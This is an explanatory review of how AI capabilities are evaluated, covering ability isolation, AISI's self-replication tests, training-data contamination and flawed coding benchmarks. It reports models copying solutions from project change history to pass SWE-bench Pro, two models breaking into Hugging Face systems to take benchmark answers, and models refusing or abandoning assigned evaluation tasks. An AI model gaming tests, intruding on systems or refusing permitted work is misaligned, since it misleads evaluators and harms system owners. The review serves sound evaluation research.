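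In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so that no single answer could be too long. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still began to fail at around eight disks. But on River Crossing, it solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs when the boat held three. A small boat leaves very few legal routes, so the number of pairs, which Apple had used to set the difficulty, was a poor measure of how hard the puzzle was.

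Apple's result still supports a narrower claim, that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes when they wrote out long, exact sequences without tools. "Reasoning" was too broad a name for the ability that failed. The models did no better when they were given the algorithm, which hints that their difficulty was in carrying out the steps rather than working out what to do.

### Supplying the plan and changing the history

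In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that many failures on long tasks are failures of execution that people have mistaken for failures of reasoning.

Some decline on longer tasks is inevitable. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the model never repairs an error, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Its success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. It reaches one half after about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%, so a gain that looks trivial on a short test can make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

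The same formula applies to Apple's puzzles. If half the attempts at the eight-disk tower had gone wrong by move 40, accuracy would be about 98.3% per move, and the model would complete all 255 moves only about 1% of the time. So a score near zero doesn't require a sudden breakdown. But at a constant 98.3%, the model would solve the five-disk tower only 58% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost always. Accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzle.

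To study execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave the models both the plan and the knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models answered directly, without writing out any working. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of these models, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

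Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The accumulated text may have been too long for the models to use well, or they may have been imitating their own mistakes. A language model's basic training is to predict what comes next in a text, and a text full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. This kept the length the same and varied only the errors.

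Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone had an effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this drop. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse as the researchers planted more errors in the history, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons but didn't test which was responsible. Reinforcement learning may make a model less likely to continue a pattern, or the model may work out each new turn without using its earlier answers.

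This is close to the best a targeted test can do, because the experimenters changed the suspected cause and held the main alternative cause fixed. A long, realistic task could hardly have produced the same evidence. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks that were more realistic, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it. But they had to rely on descriptions of what went wrong, and they admit that judging which steps in such tasks are correct is subjective.

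They also took their own task apart. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers when they did nothing else, and almost perfect at adding two numbers. Keeping a running total of numbers supplied directly went slightly worse over time, and doing everything together went much worse. Even in a task this simple, near-perfect scores on the parts gave a poor forecast of the whole. (Peng and colleagues' "horizon residual" is a way of measuring such a gap.)

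Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long work in the real world. They are clearly right that it is not sufficient, because real work involves choosing among many possible actions and often has several correct plans. It is more doubtful that improvement is necessary, since an agent doing the firm's accounts can keep the running total in a spreadsheet.

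### Losing the place in a long list

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) starts with a job much like the firm's accounts, in which an agent checks 20,000 lines of invoices against purchase orders. If the final ledger is wrong, the score doesn't show whether the agent used the wrong terms, made an arithmetic error, or skipped one invoice and matched every later line to the wrong record. The paper's test, LongTransduction, uses simpler work of the same kind, in which a model reads a long list, performs an easy operation on each entry and writes out the whole result. The four tasks are doing sums, sorting short lists of codes, replacing variables with the words they stand for, and rearranging tables.

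The researchers varied three things independently: the length of the document, the difficulty of each entry and the format of the list. The lines are numbered in one format, numbered but out of order in another, and unnumbered in the third. Tables have no numbered lines, so that task has three variants of its own. Four tasks, three formats, four levels of difficulty and six lengths, with five samples of each combination, give 1,440 documents per model.

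Averaged over seven models that anyone can download, accuracy fell by 62.8% in relative terms as documents grew from about 4,000 tokens to about 128,000, counting both input and output. It fell by 36.5% when the format changed and by 39.9% when the entries were made harder. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 91% of entries correct to 55%. At the greatest length, it produced a completely correct document 17% of the time, and four of the seven models never did.

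When a model got a sorting entry wrong, it had often written a correctly sorted list of the *wrong codes*, which suggests that it could still sort but had lost its place. Removing the line numbers cut accuracy by about two thirds on sorting and variable lookup but by only 16% on sums, which fits this explanation. Part of that loss comes from the scoring, however. Without line numbers, the grader matches answers to entries by position, so a model that skips line 40 and gets everything else right fails every line from 40 onwards. Willette and colleagues intended this, because a ledger shifted by one line would be useless too, but it means that the score can't distinguish a single skipped line from many separate errors.

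The larger problem is that the researchers restricted how the models could work. Their prompts told the models not to think, and they switched reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to the minimum. Yet in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, reasoning made self-conditioning disappear. The models also had no tools, whereas an agent with a programming language could sort every list in a few lines of code. The researchers left out the leading closed models because in pilot runs these frequently declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. The percentages therefore describe models working in a way that few people would choose for a 20,000-line ledger. The diagnosis is more useful than the percentages, as is the resulting advice to number the lines, save the output in chunks and split the job into smaller pieces.

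### Isolating the choice of experiments

*TasteVal*, from October 2026, tries to isolate what researchers call taste, meaning a sense of which problems and experiments are worth the effort. This is much harder than isolating a skill like adding numbers or keeping one's place. AI research requires both taste and implementation, such as writing code and fixing bugs. An ordinary test of whole research projects does not separate the two, so an agent with excellent ideas and poor code may get the same score as one with the opposite problem.

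*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates designing and interpreting experiments from coding them by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports back. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder is not told whether it is working for a model or a person. Two more models monitor the messages in each direction to keep both agents in their roles. The eight tasks, whose details are secret, include choosing the data for training a language model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used in AI research, and must finish within 120 hours of starting.

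Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford did the same job with the same Coder and the same budgets. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is a *compute multiplier*. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. When two runs end at different scores, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower score.

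Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, so it was more than twice as efficient as the best expert attempt. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one) and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. The baseline is demanding in one respect, because it is the best of a few human attempts, while the model's result is an average over six runs. A run of the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

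Isolating an ability may distort it. Few targeted tests check for this, but Jaffe and Sherburn's did. A researcher who can't see the code might miss a bug or a hint that someone working alone would notice, so Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 do the whole job by itself. Its multiplier was 0.84 with the work divided and 0.80 without. That is reassuring, but it covers only one model, and the interval for the ratio between the two multipliers, 0.69 to 1.67, allows for a fair-sized effect in either direction.

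The rate of progress depends on how we score the runs. The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. If we score the same runs only on the quality of their final result, ignoring how much compute they used, the doubling time is 14.6 months for the whole period. These two trends would lead to quite different forecasts of how quickly AI will speed up AI research, so it matters which measure comes closer to "taste".

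Jaffe and Sherburn measure how well a model designs experiments for a problem that someone else has chosen, and they say that choosing the problem is another part of taste. Their tasks also give the Researcher a quick, reliable score of its progress. When they withheld the score on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell to about half or less, though with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never tried the tasks without the score, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done.

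*rTaste* (2026) isolates research judgement differently, by having an agent propose five cheap experiments and rank them. A separate program then attempts all five, so the ranking can be checked against what the experiments turned out to be worth. The experiment the agent ranked first was also the one auditors valued most, more often than chance would predict. A model could be good at ranking its first ideas and bad at learning from forty hours of results, or the reverse, so the two tests could rank the same models differently without either being wrong.

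Jaffe and Sherburn also read the transcripts and found a weakness that the multiplier does not show. The people with the strongest runs first measured how much results varied between runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was real. The models were not obviously less original than the people, though. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' submissions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

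### Batteries of abilities

Each of these tests starts from a suspicion about one ability. Psychologists who measure human intelligence instead use batteries of tests, and they rely on a theory to decide which abilities to include. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to divide this into separate abilities. Researchers developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many different mental tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together.

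The result is a list of ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score: mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, holding information in mind while using it, storing new long-term memories, retrieving old ones, speed, processing images, and processing sound. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both models got zero for storing long-term memories because they retained nothing from one session to the next.

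The main argument for such a battery is that a system can compensate for missing abilities on whole tasks, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't form new memories may seem to manage without them if its users paste everything relevant into each request. This is expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to fail once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. A battery tests memory separately, so the gap shows up in the model's profile before it causes problems at work.

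*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies another advantage. Psychologists settled the list before anyone saw how AI systems performed, so a developer cannot claim success based on whichever abilities its model happens to have. The paper also notes that covering ten areas is not the same as coping with new conditions within any of them.

Adding up the ten scores also causes problems. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the battery treats intelligence as a flat checklist, on which a system can earn nine points for speed while being unable to remember anything. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also seeks to replace the simple average. Using the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores' product) would reduce GPT-5's total from 57% to zero, because it scored zero for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total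 can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile.

A deeper worry is that the list may not suit machines. The theory divides up abilities according to how scores vary among people, who share the same kind of brain and broadly similar childhoods. A language model's abilities may not divide the same way. In people, a digit-recall test may help predict performance on many other tasks because the same limits affect them, but a model can recall ten thousand digits and still lose its place in a list. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether AI systems have the abilities that people have, and the human list is right for that purpose. Its usefulness for predicting whether an agent can do the accounts is still a hypothesis.

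Even for people, good scores on a battery of tests don't guarantee competence. *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man* (1991), by the psychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess, describes three patients with injuries to the front of the brain who did well on standard tests of general ability but had great trouble organising their daily lives. Shallice and Burgess sent them to a shopping street with a few rules and a list of errands, such as buying a few small items, finding out simple facts and being at a certain place at a certain time. The patients worked inefficiently, broke rules and left errands undone, although they were capable of doing each errand on its own.

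Shallice and Burgess thought that the patients had trouble returning to an intention at the right moment when nothing around them prompted it. A standard test doesn't require this, because the examiner presents each problem, says when to start and then moves on to the next. Most targeted tests of AI also supply the prompts, including those that present a new word at every turn. The comparison shows that a battery can miss a serious deficit when nobody has thought to test for it, though it doesn't show that language models have the same deficit as the patients. Shallice and Burgess also reproduced the trouble at a desk, by giving the patients several simple tasks to divide their time between without reminders. This was a targeted test too, but they could design it only because they had learned of the problem from the patients' everyday lives.

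### Ruling a capability out

Failing a test of one part of a task may show that a system can't do the whole task, even if passing tests of every part doesn't show that it can. If the task requires a certain ability and the system lacks it, the system can't do the task. This argument is attractive for dangerous capabilities, because testing them directly would mean letting the system do something dangerous.

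The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses this approach for self-replication, meaning an AI system copying itself onto other computers without human help. Its benchmark RepliBench uses controlled, simplified environments to test the main skills this would require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for the five best models from the third quarter of 2025. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, which are the early stages, and struggled with the later stages of copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping access to them. AISI adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being told.

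Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but that AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Both findings can be true. Suppose self-replication had five stages, and a model succeeded 90% of the time at three of them, 20% at the fourth and 10% at the fifth. Its average success rate would be 60%, but if it had one try at each stage and the stages were independent, it would complete all five only about 1.5% of the time. The weakest stage therefore matters much more than the average when ruling out an ability.

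The argument assumes that the failure is real, and not the result of a poor prompt, a missing tool or a refusal. It also assumes that the tested ability is necessary, and many such arguments go wrong here. An evaluator can usually show only that a *person* would need the ability, or that the most obvious route requires it. A model that fails to open an account with a cloud provider because of an identity check might still persuade someone to open one for it.

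The four cases include several other routes of this kind. Models that couldn't write out the moves for a fifteen-disk tower could write a program to produce them. An agent that loses a running total can use a spreadsheet. The Researchers in TasteVal could keep notes while working on a problem for up to five days, and the best of them beat the experts. Hendrycks and colleagues might call the notes a contortion, which would be a fair objection if the question were whether the model has a human-like memory. But anyone who concluded from a score of zero for long-term memory that no such system could do several days of research would have been wrong.

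The inference is therefore most reliable when the evaluator has looked for other routes and closed or tested them. It also becomes less useful as models improve. While a model fails at a necessary stage, an inexpensive test of that stage can justify lighter precautions. Once the model succeeds at every necessary stage tested, the tests can no longer rule anything out, and the evaluator has to find a harder one or a safe way to test the whole task.

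## Held-out: what it means for a task to be absent from training

A pass is evidence of a capability only if the system could not have retrieved the solution. Outsiders can seldom check this because most developers keep their training data secret. The training data may contain the whole answer, a reworded version of the task, or just many similar tasks, and some of these weaken the evidence much more than others.

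### Degrees of exposure

The worst case is training on the exact task together with its solution, because a pass then shows little more than that the model can recall the solution. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Developers may collect a benchmark's files from public websites along with everything else, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that work through the answers. They may also train a finished model further on questions that imitate the benchmark, or deliberately include the test items to rank higher on a leaderboard.

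*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures exact exposure by letting a model keep writing after answering a test question. One model answered a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, and then wrote out the next few problems in the test file's order. An item counts as leaked only if the model's text matches both the complete question and the reference answer. By this standard, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1% of HumanEval and Hy3-preview-Base leaked 6.7%.

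Leaks of that size can't explain a high score. If a model has memorised a fraction x of the items and would solve a fraction a of the rest, it scores x + (1 − x)a. A model that scores 90% with 9.1% memorised must still solve 89% of the other items. But 9.1% is a minimum, since a model may have memorised many items that it never recites.

Training on a reworded copy of a short task compromises the test almost as much as training on the original, because the model only has to recognise the task and adjust a few details. Rewordings are also harder to keep out. Developers usually clean their training data by searching for strings of text that also occur in the test, according to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), and a paraphrase may share very few. That paper sorts 2,350 duplicates of problems from two programming benchmarks by how they differ from the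 original. Rewordings and translations, including translations into another programming language, made up less than 30% of the duplicates for either benchmark. The rest differed more, and the most distant had quite different problem statements but the same algorithm as a solution. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists fragments of solutions, records of discussions and synthetic data as other material that survives a search for exact copies.

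A model may also have seen the material from which the evaluator made the task. If it saw the firm's invoices and bank statements but not the accounts, the agent still has to do all the bookkeeping, and a pass keeps most of its value as evidence of capability. In software, though, the source material often includes the solution. A public code repository holds a project's files and a record of every change to them, so it eventually contains the fix that the task requires.

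Training data can give away a test's answers even when it is unrelated to the test's subject. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a test, based on exercise-bike records, in which a model could succeed by matching dates to days of the week. The model's training data contained no exercise-bike records, but 844 unrelated records paired the same dates with their days. This overlap invalidates the test as a measure of calendar arithmetic, though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which day a date fell on.

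Public discussion of a task reveals parts of it, and the harm depends on which parts. Finding the method can be most of the work in mathematics, so one hint may be worth more than half the solution. But a forum post about one entry hardly matters when the job consists of four hundred routine entries.

The mildest exposure is training on other tasks of the same form, such as preparing the accounts of a thousand other firms. The model then has no answer to recall. A pass is good evidence that it can prepare similar accounts, but much weaker evidence that it could do unfamiliar work.

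### Looking for traces

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data. Only people with access to the data can do this, and a search for matching text that finds nothing rules out little besides copies.

Outsiders can test whether a task was in the training data by prompting the model to recite it. If the model recites arbitrary details correctly, that is close to conclusive evidence that it was. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could supply it. A model can hardly deduce which wrong answer an examiner invented, even if it can deduce the right one. Failure to recite is much weaker evidence that the task was absent, because it shows only that these prompts did not bring the text out. A model can reproduce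 what a piece of code does without being able to quote it.

Another method is to alter the task. *Memorize or Generalize?* (2025) keeps the wording of a programming problem nearly the same but changes what it asks for. It then measures both how much the model's score drops and how closely its new answer resembles the solution to the old problem. A drop alone could mean that the new problem is harder, but a model that answers the old problem instead of the new one is probably relying on memory. Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, use a related approach to estimate the gap between inputs that a model has probably seen and those it probably hasn't, for eight open models on 19 benchmarks. If a model's score doesn't drop after such changes, the model wasn't depending on the exact wording, though it may still remember the general solution.

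Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no detection method is reliable across all types of contamination, kinds of access and stages of training. They rightly infer that contamination can rarely be ruled out. But the HumanEval arithmetic shows that contamination can have little effect on a score, so an evaluator also needs to know how large the effect is.

### SWE-bench Verified

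For about eighteen months, developers used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of how well AI systems could do software engineering on their own. Its problems come from 12 public Python projects. The agent gets a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write the fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had many ambiguous problems and unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers to each problem, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

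In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected limits of the models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

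Most of these flaws made the tests reject correct work. In one problem, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a repair that uses any other name fails. In another, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems for being hard, so the 59.4% flaw rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, an excellent engineer who had never seen the projects could score at most about 84%. Morph, a vendor that tracks these results, put leading models at between 80% and 95% in September 2026. OpenAI called the flawed problems "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might solve a few by guessing well, but a score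 above 90% would require many correct guesses.

OpenAI had already noticed something similar in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the project in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The unfair test accidentally exposed contamination, because a model trained on Django's later history had an advantage over one that could only program.

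To look for exposure more systematically, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the solution to each problem and 15 turns to elicit details from the model. One judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three models could reproduce some original repairs or details of the problem descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini returned details of the description and the repair, including line numbers.

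The Gemini example is the most convincing evidence of exposure because its prompt contained no hint. But it doesn't show that the model needed that exposure, since the repair replaces one symbol in a rule for valid usernames, and a competent model could work that out from the description. The passes on nearly impossible problems are better evidence that exposure raised scores. OpenAI didn't publish what share of the 500 problems each model could recite, so nobody can calculate a corrected score from its audit.

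### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its developer, Scale AI, had tried to prevent contamination in two ways. The 731 public tasks come from projects under copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale AI hoped this would discourage developers from training on these projects. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups. When OpenAI ran its questioning procedure on the new benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory.

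The benchmark had other faults. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported that many of 100 randomly chosen tasks had tests that barely checked the intended feature. In one project, the programmers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". They later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so an agent has to reproduce the mistake to pass.

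In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the total), and a separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

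By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it was again suspiciously high. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests were too lenient, which helps a weak agent. In the other flawed tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark, a correct solution might fail. This would limit an agent relying only on programming skill to about 75%, though not all of those tasks are impossible. Some agents had clearly found another way to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied the solution from the project's change history.

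OpenAI stood to gain from the retirement of SWE-bench Pro. In Artificial Analysis's index, its coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on that test and 64 to 84 on the others, and its overall score rose from 65 to 76 when a different benchmark replaced SWE-bench Pro. Still, the independent audit in February had found the same kinds of faults.

According to Morph, the best SWE-bench Pro scores under Scale AI's standard conditions in mid-September 2026 were 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the startups' private code, both by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9% in a collection of results reported mostly by the developers themselves. Contamination could explain Muse Spark's ten-point gap between public and private code, but so could slightly harder private tasks. The gap is far smaller than the one Landgrebe and Smith describe in their October paper, between 70% or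 more on SWE-bench Verified and about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was new. They concede that the newer tasks are harder, and the scores on private code since then suggest that difficulty explained much of the gap they describe.

### MirrorCode: sealed tests, familiar programs

SWE-bench problems are mostly small repairs. In MirrorCode, which the research organisation Epoch AI built with METR and released in full in June 2026, an agent rebuilds an entire program from scratch. The agent can read the documentation and run the original program on any input to see the output, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. Its version must then produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests.

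To prevent cheating, the designers hide 34% of the tests on average. An agent that saw every test could store the right outputs in a table, which would be a small, practical version of Block's machine. The designers also score each program on a separate system that doesn't have the original, so the agent's version can't secretly run it. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

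The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing on an obscure command for editing dates, so they narrowly missed the benchmark's requirement to pass every test. The human times are guesses. Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, told Epoch AI's podcast that the team had no data on them, and called his own estimate for another program of similar size "extremely speculative".

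In the results quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), 17 of the 25 programs had a perfect copy from at least one agent, and four more had a copy that passed over 99% of the tests. Agents had the most trouble with ruff, a tool that checks and tidies Python code. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led, solving 56% of tasks.

MirrorCode's tasks are long and end-to-end, but they aren't held out. The programs are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. Hidden tests don't solve this, because an agent that remembers how a program like gotree works will reproduce its behavior even on inputs the agent has never seen.

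Epoch's researchers therefore screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. The researchers conclude that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them, and they expect the ability to carry over to unfamiliar programs.

The successes support this argument better than the failures do. They suggest that an agent can rebuild a program it can't recite, whereas a failure may only mean that the program is too hard even for an agent that half remembers it. The screen also has the usual weakness of recitation tests, which is that a model that can't quote gotree might still remember how it is divided into parts. Epoch stresses that devising a structure for the whole program is a large part of the challenge. Having agents write in a different language from the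 original, sometimes one as little used as Ada, stops them from copying code directly but not from translating a design they remember. A more decisive experiment would be to commission a new program as big as gotree, never publish it, and see whether agents rebuild it as often as they rebuild public programs of the same size and difficulty.

Clark thinks the results matter most as a sign that agents can find their way around "an alien software program" by watching its inputs and outputs. That would be the most interesting finding if it were established, but the source code was probably in the training data, which would make the program less alien to the agents.

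After Epoch announced early results from MirrorCode in April 2026, a METR staff member also said that its tasks had turned out not to be very representative of those in METR's existing collection, and that models had partly saturated the benchmark (come close to its maximum score) while the team was still developing it. These objections, which are separate from memorization, limit how well MirrorCode can represent other long work and how long it can distinguish better agents from worse ones.

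### Comparing the remedies

Evaluators have several ways of keeping tasks away from models, and each blocks a different kind of exposure.

| Remedy | What it keeps out | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | The exact task, its solution and public discussion of it | Public source material |
| Tasks written after the training cut-off | Everything published about the task before that date | Older tasks that closely resemble it |
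| Closed code | The source material and the repairs it contains | Public libraries and common designs that the code relies on |
| No internet access or project history | Answers that the agent could look up during the test | Everything the model learned in training |

Private tests are expensive, and outsiders have to take their quality on trust. That matters because experts found so many faults in two benchmarks that anyone could inspect. Epoch keeps three of MirrorCode's 25 programs private. Its main leaderboard includes two of them but averages them with 13 public ones, so the published score doesn't show whether agents do worse on programs whose names aren't public. Secret test material can also leak. Clark recounts how two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, and took a benchmark's solutions from its database.

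New tasks stop being held out when later models train on more recent data. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) gives the example of LiveBench, which avoids this by continually drawing on recent sources. DeepSWE, which Artificial Analysis adopted in place of SWE-bench Pro, combines several remedies. According to Epoch AI, its developer wrote 113 tasks from scratch for 91 real projects and never submitted its solutions to them, so the answers don't end up in the projects' public code. The agents work offline, and hand-written checks test what the software does rather than how the agent wrote it.

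Cutting off internet access is the easiest remedy to apply, but it is easy to overrate. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes running the tests without a network connection and deleting every change the project's programmers made after the bug was reported. This stops an agent from looking up the programmers' fix, but it doesn't help if the model already learned the fix in training.

None of these measures prevents training on look-alike tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. A developer needs only a supply of tasks and a grader, not the real test. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a short description of the test's tasks is enough to produce similar ones. METR's time horizons depend heavily on a task collection called HCAST, whose published description lists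 what each task is about. A developer who wanted a longer time horizon could see that the list includes cybersecurity contests, then generate similar ones or pay a data company to write them.

It can also happen by accident. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, pointed out on its podcast that an AI company might buy a training environment that closely resembles someone's hidden benchmark, because ideas for benchmarks are rarely that original. MirrorCode would be especially easy to imitate, for the same reasons that it is easy to extend. A company could take any program that runs from a command line, record its output on a few thousand inputs, and reward a model for writing another program that produces the same output.

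Whether such training counts as contamination depends on how close a "close variant" has to be, and I doubt anyone can draw that line exactly. A learner driver who practises on roads like those in the test is learning to drive. Likewise, a model that has rebuilt ten thousand programs in training may be good at rebuilding programs, and a company that needs that done can rely on its score. But the score isn't evidence of a general ability to handle long projects. Burnham suggests keeping two very different benchmarks hidden, such as dull office work and video games, and watching whether scores rise on both. If only one rises, the model was probably trained for that kind of task.

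### Problems without a known answer

An unsolved problem seems to be the ideal held-out task, because the training data can't contain a solution that nobody has found. Epoch's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* applies this principle to real research questions in mathematics. Each contributor supplies a problem and a program that verifies proposed solutions. A correct answer would interest mathematicians in its own right, so its value doesn't depend on whether the result generalises to anything else.

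Burnham says the hard part is finding interesting unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. The need for a program to check them excludes many questions whose answer would be a long argument or a new theory. "Unsolved" also means only that the people who compiled the list know of no solution. An obscure paper may contain one, or a related paper may contain the decisive idea without anyone having recognised it. A model that found it there would have done something useful, but a search engine might have found it too.

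Unpublished work raises a different difficulty. An AI company's agents might prove a famous open conjecture. They couldn't have memorised a published proof, because there was none. But their proof might use the method in an unfinished draft that a mathematician had earlier shown to someone at the company.

If the method did reach the agents, they still turned it into a complete proof, which is impressive. But they didn't find the method themselves, and in research that may be the ability people most want to know about. The hint could also have reached them without being in the training data. If a staff member had put the idea in the agents' instructions, the problem would have been strictly held-out, but part of the answer would still have come from outside the agents.

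## Long: why a whole task can be harder than its parts

Completing a task is good evidence of capability only if the task is long, because an agent is unlikely to get many decisions in a row right by luck. But length also makes failures harder to interpret, because they can have different causes that imply different things about what the agent can do. An agent that can process any one invoice correctly may still get the year's accounts wrong for three reasons that Peng and colleagues list: its errors compounded, the later months were harder, or its own earlier work interfered with what it did later.

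### What "long" can mean

A task can be long in several ways that needn't go together. Peng and colleagues distinguish the fewest actions that would complete the task, the number of stages that can be checked separately, the depth of the chain in which each stage depends on the one before, the time the agent spends running, and the amount of earlier work in the model's context. Renaming a hundred files is a lot of work, but the renames hardly depend on each other. Another task might have only four stages: changing how a database is organised, then the code that stores data in it, then the interface to that code, and finally the programs that use the interface. But a mistake in the first stage can spoil the other three. Counting the agent's turns wouldn't reveal this difference, because one command can rename all hundred files, while an agent may take dozens of turns to find a single fault.

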